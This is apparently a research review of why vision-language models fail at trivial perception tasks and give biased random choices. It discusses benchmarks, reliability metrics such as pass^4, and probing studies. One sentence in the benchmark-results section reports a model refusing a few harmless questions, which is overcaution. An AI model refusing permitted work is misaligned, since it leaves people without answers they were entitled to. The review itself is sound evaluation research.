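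The study covered six open models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B, on three sets of questions about what an image shows. Depending on the model and the question set, 40% to 97% of cases were insensitive. The models still responded to images in general. When Zhang blurred the whole picture for Qwen3-VL-8B, only 6% of a sample of 200 cases were insensitive, compared with about 42% when the blur covered only the relevant region.

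Zhang tested whether the encoders had registered the blur by training probes to tell the blurred pictures from the originals in 83 cases where Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, while the six models' most likely next piece of text changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang concludes that the encoder represents the change but the language model doesn't pass it on, and measures this disconnect as the first rate minus the second, which is 0.66 to 0.71. That difference overstates the disconnect, because a probe that had learned nothing would still be right half the time. Detecting a blur is also easier than extracting the detail needed to answer the question.

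Zhang attributes the insensitivity to the samples (individual pairs of picture and question) and to the way developers usually pretrain such models, rather than to any particular model. Different models tended to be insensitive on the same samples. The correlation between two models' rankings of the samples averaged 0.40, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Models from different families still reached 0.37, and the larger Qwen2.5-VL model was no more sensitive than the smaller one.

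The six models may agree because the same software chose the region to blur for all of them. If it picked the wrong place, every model would be right to ignore the change. Zhang acknowledges that the software worked poorly on charts and diagrams. The models may also be able to answer some questions from the rest of the scene, without the blurred part. These possibilities support the claim that the samples matter, but they make it less certain that the models fail on them.

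An unchanged answer isn't necessarily wrong. A spoon may still be recognisable after blurring, and a model that keeps its answer then shows the stability that tests with harmless changes reward. On the object-presence test POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 10.5% of the fifth of samples where it was least sensitive and on none of the fifth where it was most sensitive. On MMVP, which tests basic visual features, it was wrong on 15% of the least sensitive fifth and 25% of the most sensitive. Low sensitivity can therefore help identify likely errors on some kinds of question but be misleading on others.

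### A small model that learned by imitation

Training by imitation can leave gaps even when no image is involved. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) describes training a small language model on the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia had a conventional program solve a million random boards, wrote each starting board and its moves as a sequence of tokens, and trained the model only to continue these sequences.

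The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards. On 2,996 of them it made exactly the moves the program would have made. Memorising can't explain this, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements. Yet the model failed on a board that needed only one move and on one that was already solved. In both cases it started with wrong moves that it gave a probability of more than 97%, and eventually tried to slide a tile that couldn't move.

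The cause is the choice of training boards. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would probably include none. The model therefore almost never had to start from a nearly solved position. Every training sequence ends with such positions, but only after a long list of earlier moves.

The puzzle shows that a network can be highly accurate on typical cases but confidently wrong on an easy one that was rare in training. A five-legged dog is similarly rare. The comparison is limited to that rarity, because Bhatia's model received no image, while a vision-language model receives an image showing the fifth leg and still answers "4".

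### Stable errors and unstable answers

If an expectation causes an error, the error should recur and lean in one direction. Results on the altered pictures fit this prediction well. Vo and colleagues ran their full test five times on o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, the most common answer to a question made up 93% of the five replies. The models were right 18% of the time, and at least one of the five attempts was right on only 27% of questions. The view also explains why Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to answer "5" when shown more than five overlapping circles, if the Olympic rings are the reason. Models also favour certain numbers when asked to pick one at random, though that task has no image to contradict their answer.

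Answers that flip are harder to explain this way. When the butterfly picture moved two pixels, the question and the subject stayed the same, so any expectation about them should have stayed the same. In the sum above, E is fixed and only V can change. If E and V nearly cancel, a slight change in V can flip the answer, so we can use the view to predict which pictures are at risk. But it doesn't explain why a two-pixel shift should change V at all, let alone enough to produce the large swings in probability that Rosenfeld and colleagues measured.

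The view predicts that when a change to the picture weakens the visual evidence, answers will move towards the expected one. Results on POPE partly support this, since the Qwen3-VL models tended to answer "no" without a usable picture and many alterations moved their answers towards "no". The sideways shifts that Wani and colleagues tried on SEEDBench showed no such tendency, since they turned slightly more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. These counts aren't conclusive because they don't record which answer was expected, but a strong pull towards familiar and usually correct answers should have produced more corrections than new mistakes.

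## The view that models have the ability but do not use it every time

On a third view, most failures on trivial tasks are lapses, meaning that the model can do the task and usually does, but fails on some attempts or some versions of the question. For example, a model that recognises two butterflies in one copy of a picture but not in the next can't simply lack the ability to recognise butterflies. Supporters add that benchmarks hide these lapses, because they usually report a model's average score or how many questions it gets right at least once in several attempts, and neither figure shows whether the model would succeed every time.

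### Jagged intelligence

Many people call this mixture of strength and weakness "jagged intelligence", a term that Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, introduced on social media in July 2024. Karpathy wrote that some things work extremely well by human standards and others fail catastrophically, "and it's not always obvious which is which" (quoted in Metz, 2026, *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*). According to *Phrase*, a post on a linguistics mailing list, the term was probably inspired by a 2023 paper on the "jagged technological frontier". In that paper's experiment, AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar.

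The phrase has since spread to journalism and economics. Metz uses it when discussing which jobs AI might replace. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats jaggedness as an information problem, in which a model that is very good on average can still be hard to use productively if people can't tell where it is unreliable.

Calling a model "jagged" describes a pattern without explaining it. A model that always solved equations and always miscounted circles would be jagged, but it would have no lapses, since it would never fail at a task it could do. One rival explanation is that models don't carry a skill over from one task to a similar one. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". To tell lapses from missing skills, researchers have to ask the same question several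 times and ask close variants of it.

### Measuring success once and success every time

Google DeepMind published a test of this kind on 24 November 2026. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, put each of 544 questions, or prompts, to a model six times. If n is the number of answers (here six) and c the number of correct ones, then

pass@1 = c / n

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

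pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Imagine drawing k of the six answers at random without putting any back. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of them is right, and pass^k is the chance that all of them are. The study uses k = 4, which gives these values for a single prompt:

| Correct answers out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
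|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The prompts come in 136 families of four. For a family,

family pass@4 = 1 − Π (1 − pass@4 of each prompt)

family pass^4 = Π (pass^4 of each prompt),

where Π means multiplying over the four prompts. Both measures involve 16 answers, four for each prompt. Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the 16 is right, and family pass^4 is the chance that all of them are. Kelly and colleagues average each measure over all prompts or all families, and call the difference between the two family measures the Family Reliability Gap.

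The five best models in the study averaged 96.9% on pass@1, 95.5% on pass^4 and 85.8% on family pass^4. The last two scores are far higher than they would be if the models' errors were independent. With independent errors, a model that gets 97% of answers right would get four in a row right with a probability of 0.97^4, or 88.5%, and 16 in a row with a probability of 0.97^16, or 61.4%.

The errors must therefore be concentrated on certain prompts. Suppose instead that a model always gets 97% of prompts right and always gets the other 3% wrong. Its pass^4 would be 97%, and if the bad prompts were scattered at random among the families, its family pass^4 would be 0.97^4, or 88.5%. The reported averages are much closer to these numbers than to the ones for independent errors. The best models usually seem to fail by getting particular questions wrong repeatedly, rather than by making occasional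 mistakes.

### How the questions were chosen

Kelly and colleagues drew up a list of basic skills from widely shared social media posts about elementary mistakes. They then wrote new questions, called seeds, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A seed had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a failure had to seem absurd for a leading model. At least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also had to fail it at least once in four attempts.

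For each seed, the researchers wrote variants by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the layout. They kept only variants that at least one model on a slightly larger panel got wrong, which left 315 families. Four people then tried each seed without tools, and the researchers dropped the 64 families whose seed was solved by fewer than three people. An audit removed 115 of the remaining 251 families because of ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task too much. The large share removed shows how hard it is to write a trivial question with only one defensible answer.

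The study's main limitation is that it selected questions that models fail. The results don't estimate how often models get ordinary easy questions wrong, because the researchers discarded questions that every model on the panel answered correctly. Estimating the everyday error rate would require a random sample of the questions people ask. Comparisons between models are still valid, but the filter may favour some models. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main comparison came out after the researchers had written the questions, so the panels that screened new questions consisted of earlier models from the same companies. But answers from models in the comparison did influence the audit and the choice of which variant to drop from each family.

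On the 136 seeds in the final test, people were right 90.8% of the time and typically took about a minute. Twelve of the models had a higher pass@1 than that over the whole set. But the researchers attributed all the human errors on these seeds to slips rather than to flaws in the questions, and they didn't have the same people answer each question repeatedly. The study therefore can't show whether a careful person would do better than a model on family pass^4.

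### What the exam found

The table shows the five models with the highest family pass^4 and three others, all at the highest reasoning setting tested.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass@4 | Family pass^4 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% | 7.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 100% | 86.9% | 13.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 100% | 85.8% | 14.2 |
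| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 100% | 83.4% | 16.6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 100% | 80.5% | 19.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 73.7% | 26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 99.3% | 63.0% | 36.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% | 80.1 |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest gap of the 18 models and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite the largest. Small differences between models in pass@1 became large ones in family pass^4. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in pass@1 and 29.4 points behind in family pass^4. Part of the 29.4-point difference does not reflect ability, because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer a few harmless questions, which lowered its family pass^4 by 4.4 points.

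Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these tasks, it is rarely because they lack the underlying ability. Their main evidence is that family pass@4 is close to 100%. But this measure is very lenient, because a model guessing at random among five options would get at least one of 16 answers right 97% of the time (1 − 0.8^16). With its reasoning set to the minimum, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got only 38% of answers right and still scored 89% on family pass@4.

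The measure also counts success on one prompt as evidence of ability on the other three. In one family, each picture shows words in coloured letters. The seed task is to name the colour of the second letter of every word, and the variants cover the third letters, the vowels and the second consonants. A model may read the colours correctly in one picture but be unable to make them out in another.

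Their second piece of evidence is stronger. If a model lacked a skill, it should fail most of the prompts in a family that requires it. But in 61% to 85% of the families where the top 12 models had any failure, they failed on only one prompt and answered the other three correctly all six times. Failing one prompt was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. A missing general skill, such as an inability to count, is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the errors.

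Many of the errors are consistent rather than random lapses. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from prompts it got right between one and five times. Weaker models have many lapses, but the strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, mostly fails on the same prompts every time. The reported scores imply that it missed about 11 of the 544 prompts on every attempt, and that these account for roughly 90% of its wrong answers. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, prompts missed every time can account for at most about half of the wrong answers.

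Different models also tended to fail on the same prompt in a family. If each model's failures fell on a random prompt, the most-failed prompt would account for about 43% of a family's failures on average, but it accounted for 61%. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. They failed it in 78 of 108 attempts, while the other three prompts together had 11 failures. Something about that variant must be difficult for models in general.

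A wrong reference answer would produce the same pattern. To check, Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review the failures, and it flagged only 3% of the wrong answers as possibly correct. Wrong reference answers therefore explain little of the overall result, but they could matter more for the best model, which made only about 73 errors in 3,264 attempts.

### Errors on images

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the prompts contained an image. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes after reading one failed response for each combination of model and prompt. Because it was also one of the models tested, the researchers repeated the analysis with Gemini 4 Carbon, which chose the same cause in 84% of cases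 and put the visual share at 72%.

Of 303 counting errors, 173 were near misses, usually off by one. Partly hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, played a part in 16% of the failed combinations. Losing visual detail would produce mistakes like these. The results also give weaker support to the view that models rely on learned expectations. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the question and overlooked what had changed.

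The clearest lapses involved text. In 132 failed combinations, the model made a mistake while following a simple written procedure, and 111 of these involved the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

Longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text, as the scores of Gemini 4 Carbon show.

| Type of task | Family pass^4, low reasoning effort | Family pass^4, high reasoning effort |
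|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following rules | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Reasoning and language | 63.1% | 83.7% |
| Space and position | 67.9% | 73.1% |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |

Across all 18 models, more effort raised family pass^4 by an average of 28.5 points on tasks with strict constraints but by only 1.9 points on counting objects in pictures. This fits the idea that reasoning can help a model notice a mistake in what it has written, but doesn't help much if the model misread the picture.

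Human agreement is a poor guide to which images a model will get wrong. The models were right 81% of the time on vision seeds that all four people solved, compared with 88% on those that only three people solved.

### The same question in different words

Repeated attempts can reveal a lapse only if the model's answers vary. With sampling switched off, a model gives the same answer to the same input every time, so pass@4 and pass^4 are equal even if a small change to the input would change the answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the butterfly error under these conditions by changing the picture. Changing the wording while keeping the picture the same can also expose such errors.

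In *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025) did this with TableTest, a set of computer-generated pictures of objects side by side on a table. They used all 4,032 arrangements of two objects drawn from a set of 64, such as a blender to the right of a cupcake. All eight types of prompt tested whether the model could identify the object on the left. They also replaced each picture with a written description to check whether the model could answer without interpreting an image. The table shows results for five of the eight prompt types and two of the three models tested.

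| Task | Llama 3.2, picture | Llama 3.2, description | Idefics2, picture | Idefics2, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a statement true or false | 86% | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Choose a true statement from four | 86% | 93% | 84% | 95% |
| Choose a false statement from four | 44% | 85% | 43% | 86% |
| Name the object on each side | 26% | 96% | 39% | 88% |
| Fill in "left" or "right" | 74% | 93% | 84% | 100% |

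Guessing would give 50% on the first three tasks. Llama 3.2 could usually tell from a picture whether a statement about left and right was true, but it did worse than chance when it had to choose a false one. It also did poorly at completing a sentence with the names of the two objects, even though it recognised each object alone at least 96% of the time and could complete the sentence when given a description.

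Wording affected the results even when the meaning stayed the same. "The cupcake is to the left of the blender" and "the blender is to the right of the cupcake" describe the same scene, but in 85% of its choices, Llama 3.2 picked a statement that named the right-hand object first. The third model, InstructBLIP, judged 73% of true statements correctly but only 23% of false ones, which suggests that it mostly answered "true" whatever the picture showed.

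These results are good evidence that a model can take in a fact from a picture and then fail to use it. But "lapse" is a misleading word for a failure that happens on most pictures when the question takes a certain form. The model's ability seems to depend on the kind of question. All three models are small and old, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in current ones.

### Questions that models miss on every attempt

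If lapses caused most failures, asking again should usually produce a right answer. Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide a way to check this in *Blind-Spots-Bench*. In October 2025, they asked students on a graduate AI course at EPFL, a Swiss university, for questions that seemed easy for people but that leading chatbots got wrong. Of the 235 questions left after cleaning, 43 combine a picture with a written answer, 84 ask for a new image and the rest involve only text. In one question, a drawer in a dark room holds red, white and green socks, the light comes on, and the chatbot must say how many socks you have to take out to get a matching pair. The answer is two, because you can see the colours, but in the familiar version of the puzzle the room stays dark and the answer is four.

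Each model made four attempts at every question that called for text. We can use the reported scores to calculate what share of a model's wrong answers came from questions it missed all four times, by dividing the share of questions it never solved by its average share of wrong answers.

| Model and type of question | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in four | Wrong answers that came from questions never solved |
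|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, text only | 84.0% | 89.8% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5, with a picture | 58.7% | 74.4% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, text only | 83.3% | 90.7% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a picture | 66.9% | 76.7% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, text only | 76.2% | 83.3% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with a picture | 64.5% | 83.7% | 46% |

In five of the six rows, more than half of the wrong answers came from questions the model never solved. But the models had only four attempts at each question, and a model with a 20% chance of answering correctly would fail all four 41% of the time. The picture results come from only 43 questions, and no model got more than 60% right on counting objects in a picture. As in Humanity's First Exam, the choice of questions makes failure more likely, and Santelmo and colleagues didn't measure how well people do.

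Models also tend to fail on the same questions in *SpatiaLab* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning that records how many of five models solved each question. On 137 questions about three-dimensional geometry, the models were right 41% of the time on average. If their errors were unrelated and all the questions were equally hard, we would expect no model to solve at most about nine questions, and all five to solve at most about two. In fact, no model solved 30 of them, and all five solved 14. Some of these questions, such as predicting whether a structure is stable, are harder than counting a few objects, so this is weaker evidence about trivial tasks.

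The lapse view is even harder to reconcile with the results on altered pictures of animals, logos and flags. The scores from Vo and colleagues' five repeated runs imply that about 89% of the wrong answers came from questions that the model missed in all five. Models have also scored close to zero on a visual test called ActiveVision, so they can have succeeded only rarely.

A model that fails every time may still have the ability, because repeating a question tests only one way of asking it. GPT-4.1 did much better on the altered animals once Vo and colleagues added labelled examples and a warning, so it could evidently count the legs in many pictures for which it had given the usual number when asked the plain question. The same help barely improved o4-mini's accuracy, so an unused ability explains few of that model's failures.

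## Whether visual errors and random-number errors share a cause

GPT-4o changes 8% of its answers when an image shifts a few pixels sideways, and when asked for a random number, it gives the same one 78% of the time. The language model writes the answer in both tasks, so a single fault there could cause both failures, but they could also have separate causes.

### Opposite requirements

Let P(a | x, t) be the probability that a model gives answer a to image x and text t. If g is a harmless change to the image, such as a two-pixel shift, a stable model satisfies

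P(a | g(x), t) = P(a | x, t) for every answer a.

A model that follows a text-only request to choose at random among n options satisfies

P(a | t) = 1/n for every option a.

When an irrelevant change to an image shifts a model's probabilities, the model is reacting too much to its input. A model asked for a random number reacts too little to the instruction, and still favors one number when all should be equally likely.

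Meeting one requirement doesn't help with the other. A model that answered "yes" to every question about a picture and "42" to every request for a number would keep the same answer when a picture shifted, but its numbers wouldn't be random.

With two options, a stable answer requires the gap between their scores to stay the same, while a fair draw requires the gap to be zero. A large gap makes an answer harder to change, since a shift that moves the gap by 1 can't reverse a lead of 5. In a coin flip, a lead of 5 makes one side come up 99.3% of the time. Anything that only widens the gap should therefore make a model's random choices worse without making its visual answers less stable.

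### Three hypotheses

The common-fault hypothesis is that both kinds of error occur because the language model often has the right information but uses it badly when it answers. That information might be the number of legs on an animal in a picture, or the odds for a random draw, which GPT-4o can write down correctly but doesn't follow.

Training that exaggerates small preferences could be such a fault. Suppose training multiplied every difference between scores by ten. A shift that used to move the probability of "yes" from 55% to 45% would now move it from 88% to 12%, a wide swing like those in the butterfly example. If 42 used to score 0.6 higher than each of the other 99 numbers, its probability would rise from 1.8% to 80%. The same change would therefore produce both the wide swings and the favourite number. But it would not produce extra flips with sampling off, because multiplying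 all the differences by ten doesn't change which answer scores highest.

Under the separate-faults hypothesis, a model changes its answer after a small image change because of how it takes in or passes on visual information. It favors some options when asked to choose at random because of the probabilities that training gives to words and numbers. The language model may make both errors worse, but fixing one would not fix the other.

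The two failures may also have nothing in common except that standard benchmarks test for neither. A benchmark usually shows each picture once, so it can't detect an answer that changes when the picture shifts slightly. It also can't detect a favourite number by grading one reply, because 42 is a valid answer. Developers would then have had little reason to correct either failure, which would explain why both last but not how they arise.

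### Counting stones on a Go board

Counting gives some of the clearest evidence of a fault on the language side. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model from scratch to control what it learned. The model had to count the black stones in pictures of 19 × 19 Go boards and ignore the white ones. Each stone was the size of one 14-pixel patch.

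Researchers first taught the language part of a multimodal model to count characters in text, up to 99. They then trained the whole model to count stones but never showed it more than 49. They continued the text training during this stage so that the model would not forget the larger numbers.

| Task | 0–49 | 50–99 | 100–120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count characters in text | 100% correct | 100% correct | Fails |
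| Count black stones in a picture | 100% correct | 0% correct | Fails |
| Probe on the visual encoder's output | Recovers the count | Recovers the count | Recovers the count |

The probe used each patch's list of numbers to predict whether the patch held a black stone, and the researchers added up its predictions. They trained it only on boards with up to 49 stones, but the totals matched the true counts on boards with up to 120. When they hid the patches of up to four stones from the model on boards within the trained range, the model's answer fell by exactly the number hidden in nearly every case. The model was therefore using the features that the probe had found.

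The model could also compare quantities it couldn't name. Its task was to determine whether a picture contained as many black stones as a text contained characters. For 50 to 99 stones, Pang and colleagues report an accuracy above 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers conclude that the model retains the quantity but can't connect it to the right number word. The probe shows only that the encoder's output distinguishes every stone. It doesn't show that the network calculated a total, because the researchers did the adding themselves. The comparison task is better evidence that the network calculated one, although a rough estimate could be enough when the two quantities are far apart.

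The model's wrong counts clustered on 49, 5 and 6, and sometimes it wrote nothing. The largest count in its training on pictures was 49. The answers 5 and 6 may arise because the model writes numbers one digit at a time. In that training, a first digit of 5 or more was always the whole answer, so the model may have begun some counts in the fifties and sixties correctly and then stopped. Pang and colleagues instead treat these answers as memorised defaults.

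### From a toy model to a large one

An experiment like this can show that a particular gap in training is enough to cause a failure. The model had learned the number words and could detect the stones, but its training never paired the larger counts with pictures. This doesn't establish that large models miscount for the same reason, because nobody deliberately kept pictures of six circles out of GPT-4o's training, and the toy model has only two layers in its encoder and two in its language part.

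Pang and colleagues repeated the main tests on Qwen3-VL-32B, using 6 × 6 boards with up to 20 black stones. Its counts became unreliable above about five stones and were almost never right by 15, but it counted characters in text much better. A probe on the encoder's output missed the true count by less than 0.1 stones on average. Probes also read the stones with more than 99% accuracy through the first 40 layers of the language model and only slightly less accurately in the last 20 or so.

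The large model's errors were scattered widely around the true count instead of clustering on a few numbers like the toy model's. A fault after the encoder could produce either pattern, but the two models may have different faults. The check also covers only one kind of object and one model, because the other open models tested were too inaccurate even with fewer than ten stones.

The most important result for the question of a common cause is that the toy model could count in text. It could write "75" after counting 75 characters but not after seeing a picture of 75 stones, so it could produce the number but lacked a link from visual information to it. A request for a random number doesn't use that link.

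Pang and colleagues also found that the two kinds of counting relied on entirely different attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, in 73.6% of test cases. They take this as evidence of separate internal systems for pictures and text. But the toy model's language part has only four heads, so if each task depended on a single head chosen at random, the two tasks would use different heads 75% of the time.

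### Information that the language model holds but doesn't use

Studies of everyday photographs also find errors where the needed information was available. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura et al., 2026) tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. At every layer of the language model, the researchers checked whether the correct word ranked above competing words for each visual token from the object, such as "yellow" above "red" and "blue". They trained a simple classifier on the results and used a second classifier to check whether the model had located the object.

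Both kinds of evidence were present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. The classifiers are imperfect, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower limit. Let u be the true share of errors where the information was present, m the share where the classifiers found nothing, and r the chance that they find nothing when the information really is missing. Then

m ≥ (1 − u) × r, so u ≥ 1 − m / r.

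For LLaVA, m is 15.6%. The estimate of r is how often the classifiers found nothing after noise was added to the object. The resulting limits are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. These limits hold only if the classifiers would find nothing at least as often when the information is truly missing as they did with the noise.

As a further check, they made the language model pay more attention to the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the classifiers had found the information and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, but most errors remained, and the method required someone to mark the object in advance. The models may often have had trouble finding the right part of the picture, rather than trouble choosing the word for it.

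*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the altered pictures of Vo and colleagues, in which a familiar subject has an unusual number of parts. It probes each layer at the end of the question, the point from which the model begins its answer, to estimate the probability of each count from 1 to 9. When the model answered with the familiar count, the true count had a probability above 50% at some middle layer in 49.8% of cases for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and 62.5% for one with 7 billion. The familiar count became more probable than the true count in later layers.

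This is the visual error most like a favourite random number, since in both cases the model ends up giving an answer it was already biased towards. But in the other half or so of the 3B model's cases, the probes never found the true count that clearly, so a late switch to that kind of answer can't explain all of these errors.

Information can also become harder to recover as it passes from the visual encoder to the language model. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested whether probes could recover the positions of data points in charts. The probes were 100% accurate on the visual encoders of all three models tested but less accurate on the language layers. A fault in this transfer could cause many visual errors, but it can't cause a preference for 42, because a text-only request doesn't pass through the visual encoder.

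Tracing both kinds of error to the language model therefore doesn't show that they share a cause. The model might handle visual information and random choices badly for different reasons.

### Changing the picture and changing the wording

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested whether the questions a model answers inconsistently when the picture changes are also the ones it answers inconsistently when the wording changes. They had a language model reword each question ten ways, then used entropy to measure how much Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers varied across the versions of a question. If every version gets the same answer, the entropy is zero and the question counts as stable.

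| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Stability when the picture changes, and confidence | 0.76 |
| Stability when the wording changes, and confidence | 0.28 |
| Stability when the picture changes, and when the wording changes | 0.26 |

Low confidence could explain why some questions are unstable in both tests. In a simple linear model where confidence is the only link, the correlation between the two kinds of stability would be 0.76 × 0.28 = 0.21, not far below the measured 0.26.

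Rosenfeld and colleagues used a more general measure, mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Accounting for confidence reduced the mutual information between the two kinds of stability to 27.6% of its original value, so confidence explains most of the relationship. They take the remainder as a sign of a direct link.

That remainder may be partly an artefact. They sorted each of the three quantities into ten groups, which makes 1,000 possible combinations, and having few questions in each combination can create apparent links by chance. Changing the number of groups made little difference to their result, which makes this explanation somewhat less likely. Confidence is also an imperfect measure of how hard a question is for the model, so any difficulty it doesn't capture would show up as a direct link.

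The correlations are relevant to the common-fault hypothesis because instability due to wording must arise in the language model. But the overlap doesn't require a shared fault there. If the encoder captures a detail only weakly, two answers can end up almost equally likely, and rewording the question can then change the answer as easily as shifting the image slightly can.

Differences in confidence are a problem for the common-fault hypothesis. Visual answers tend to be unstable when the model's confidence is low, whereas a model that keeps answering 42 is far too confident in one number. A common fault would have to make the gap in confidence between answers too small for some visual questions and too large for random choices. Exaggerated preferences could explain exceptions such as the wide swings on the butterfly picture, but not the usual instability at low confidence.

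### Both kinds of failure without a picture

Jang and colleagues found something like both failures in a text-only task. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of people, with details such as age and education, and had it answer survey questions as each person might. When they repeated each prompt 50 times, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the person-question pairs.

Changing the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the description made the answers vary more, raising their entropy by an average of 0.6 bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy. GPT-4o's answers thus varied too little when the prompt stayed the same and too much when the prompt changed in ways that shouldn't matter. This is the best available evidence that the two failures can occur together in the language model alone.

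Smaller changes in wording had less effect, however. When Jang and colleagues changed only spaces, punctuation and an opening phrase, the entropy rose by less than 0.01 bits for GPT-4o. These changes are closer to a two-pixel shift than reordering a list is, though the comparison is rough because pixels and punctuation can't be measured on the same scale.

Very small differences can still change an answer in text. Ansari ran the same models with the same prompts on two computers that round numbers slightly differently. With sampling off, the models chose the same number on both computers in 93.6% of 125 comparisons. Near-ties between the most probable numbers are a likely reason for the mismatches, especially in base models, which give many numbers similar probabilities. Such near-ties can make answers fragile in both visual and random-number tasks, whatever caused the near-ties.

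### Random choices among pictures

No published study appears to have tested the same set of models on both shifted images and repeated requests for a random number. Separate studies have tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 on these tasks. The two models changed their answers about equally often when images were shifted sideways, and both answered 7 almost every time when asked for a number from 1 to 10. Two models with such similar results can't show whether models that do worse on one task also tend to do worse on the other.

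Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, come closest to a joint test. They wrote 100 random-choice tasks in text and 100 with pictures, such as choosing one of several identical objects. Each of seven models attempted every task 50 times at a temperature of 1, with written reasoning switched off. The table gives the entropy of their choices as a share of its maximum, so 1 means an even spread and 0 means the same choice every time.

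| Model | Text, English | Pictures, English | Text, Chinese | Pictures, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| GPT 5.1 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

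In English, models that chose more evenly in text also tended to choose more evenly among pictures. The correlation across the seven models is 0.87 in English but only 0.25 in Chinese. So even when both tasks involve random choice, choosing evenly in one doesn't reliably predict choosing evenly in the other, and the language of the request can change which models do well. Seven models are too few to establish how strong the relationship is.

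One task combines the two requirements from the start of this section. The model sees four copies of a rose, one with a very faint blur at its edge, and has to choose one at random. Each rose should have a 25% chance of being chosen, regardless of the blur. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the blurred rose in 44 of 50 English calls and all 50 Chinese ones. GPT 5.1 chose it in 25 English calls but mostly chose the fourth rose in Chinese.

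Zheng and colleagues attribute the preferences to the blur, which they judged people would notice only through deliberate comparison. But the blurred rose was third in the row, and a preference for the third position could produce the same result. In another of their tasks, most models favoured the third of four blank options, labelled C. If the blur were responsible, a model should switch its choice to another rose when that rose is blurred instead.

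### Which hypothesis fits best

A separate visual fault best explains, at least in part, why answers change after small image shifts. Azulay and Weiss found the problem in image classifiers in 2018, before vision-language models or instruction tuning existed in their current form. Shifman and Weiss later found it in modern image encoders with no language model attached.

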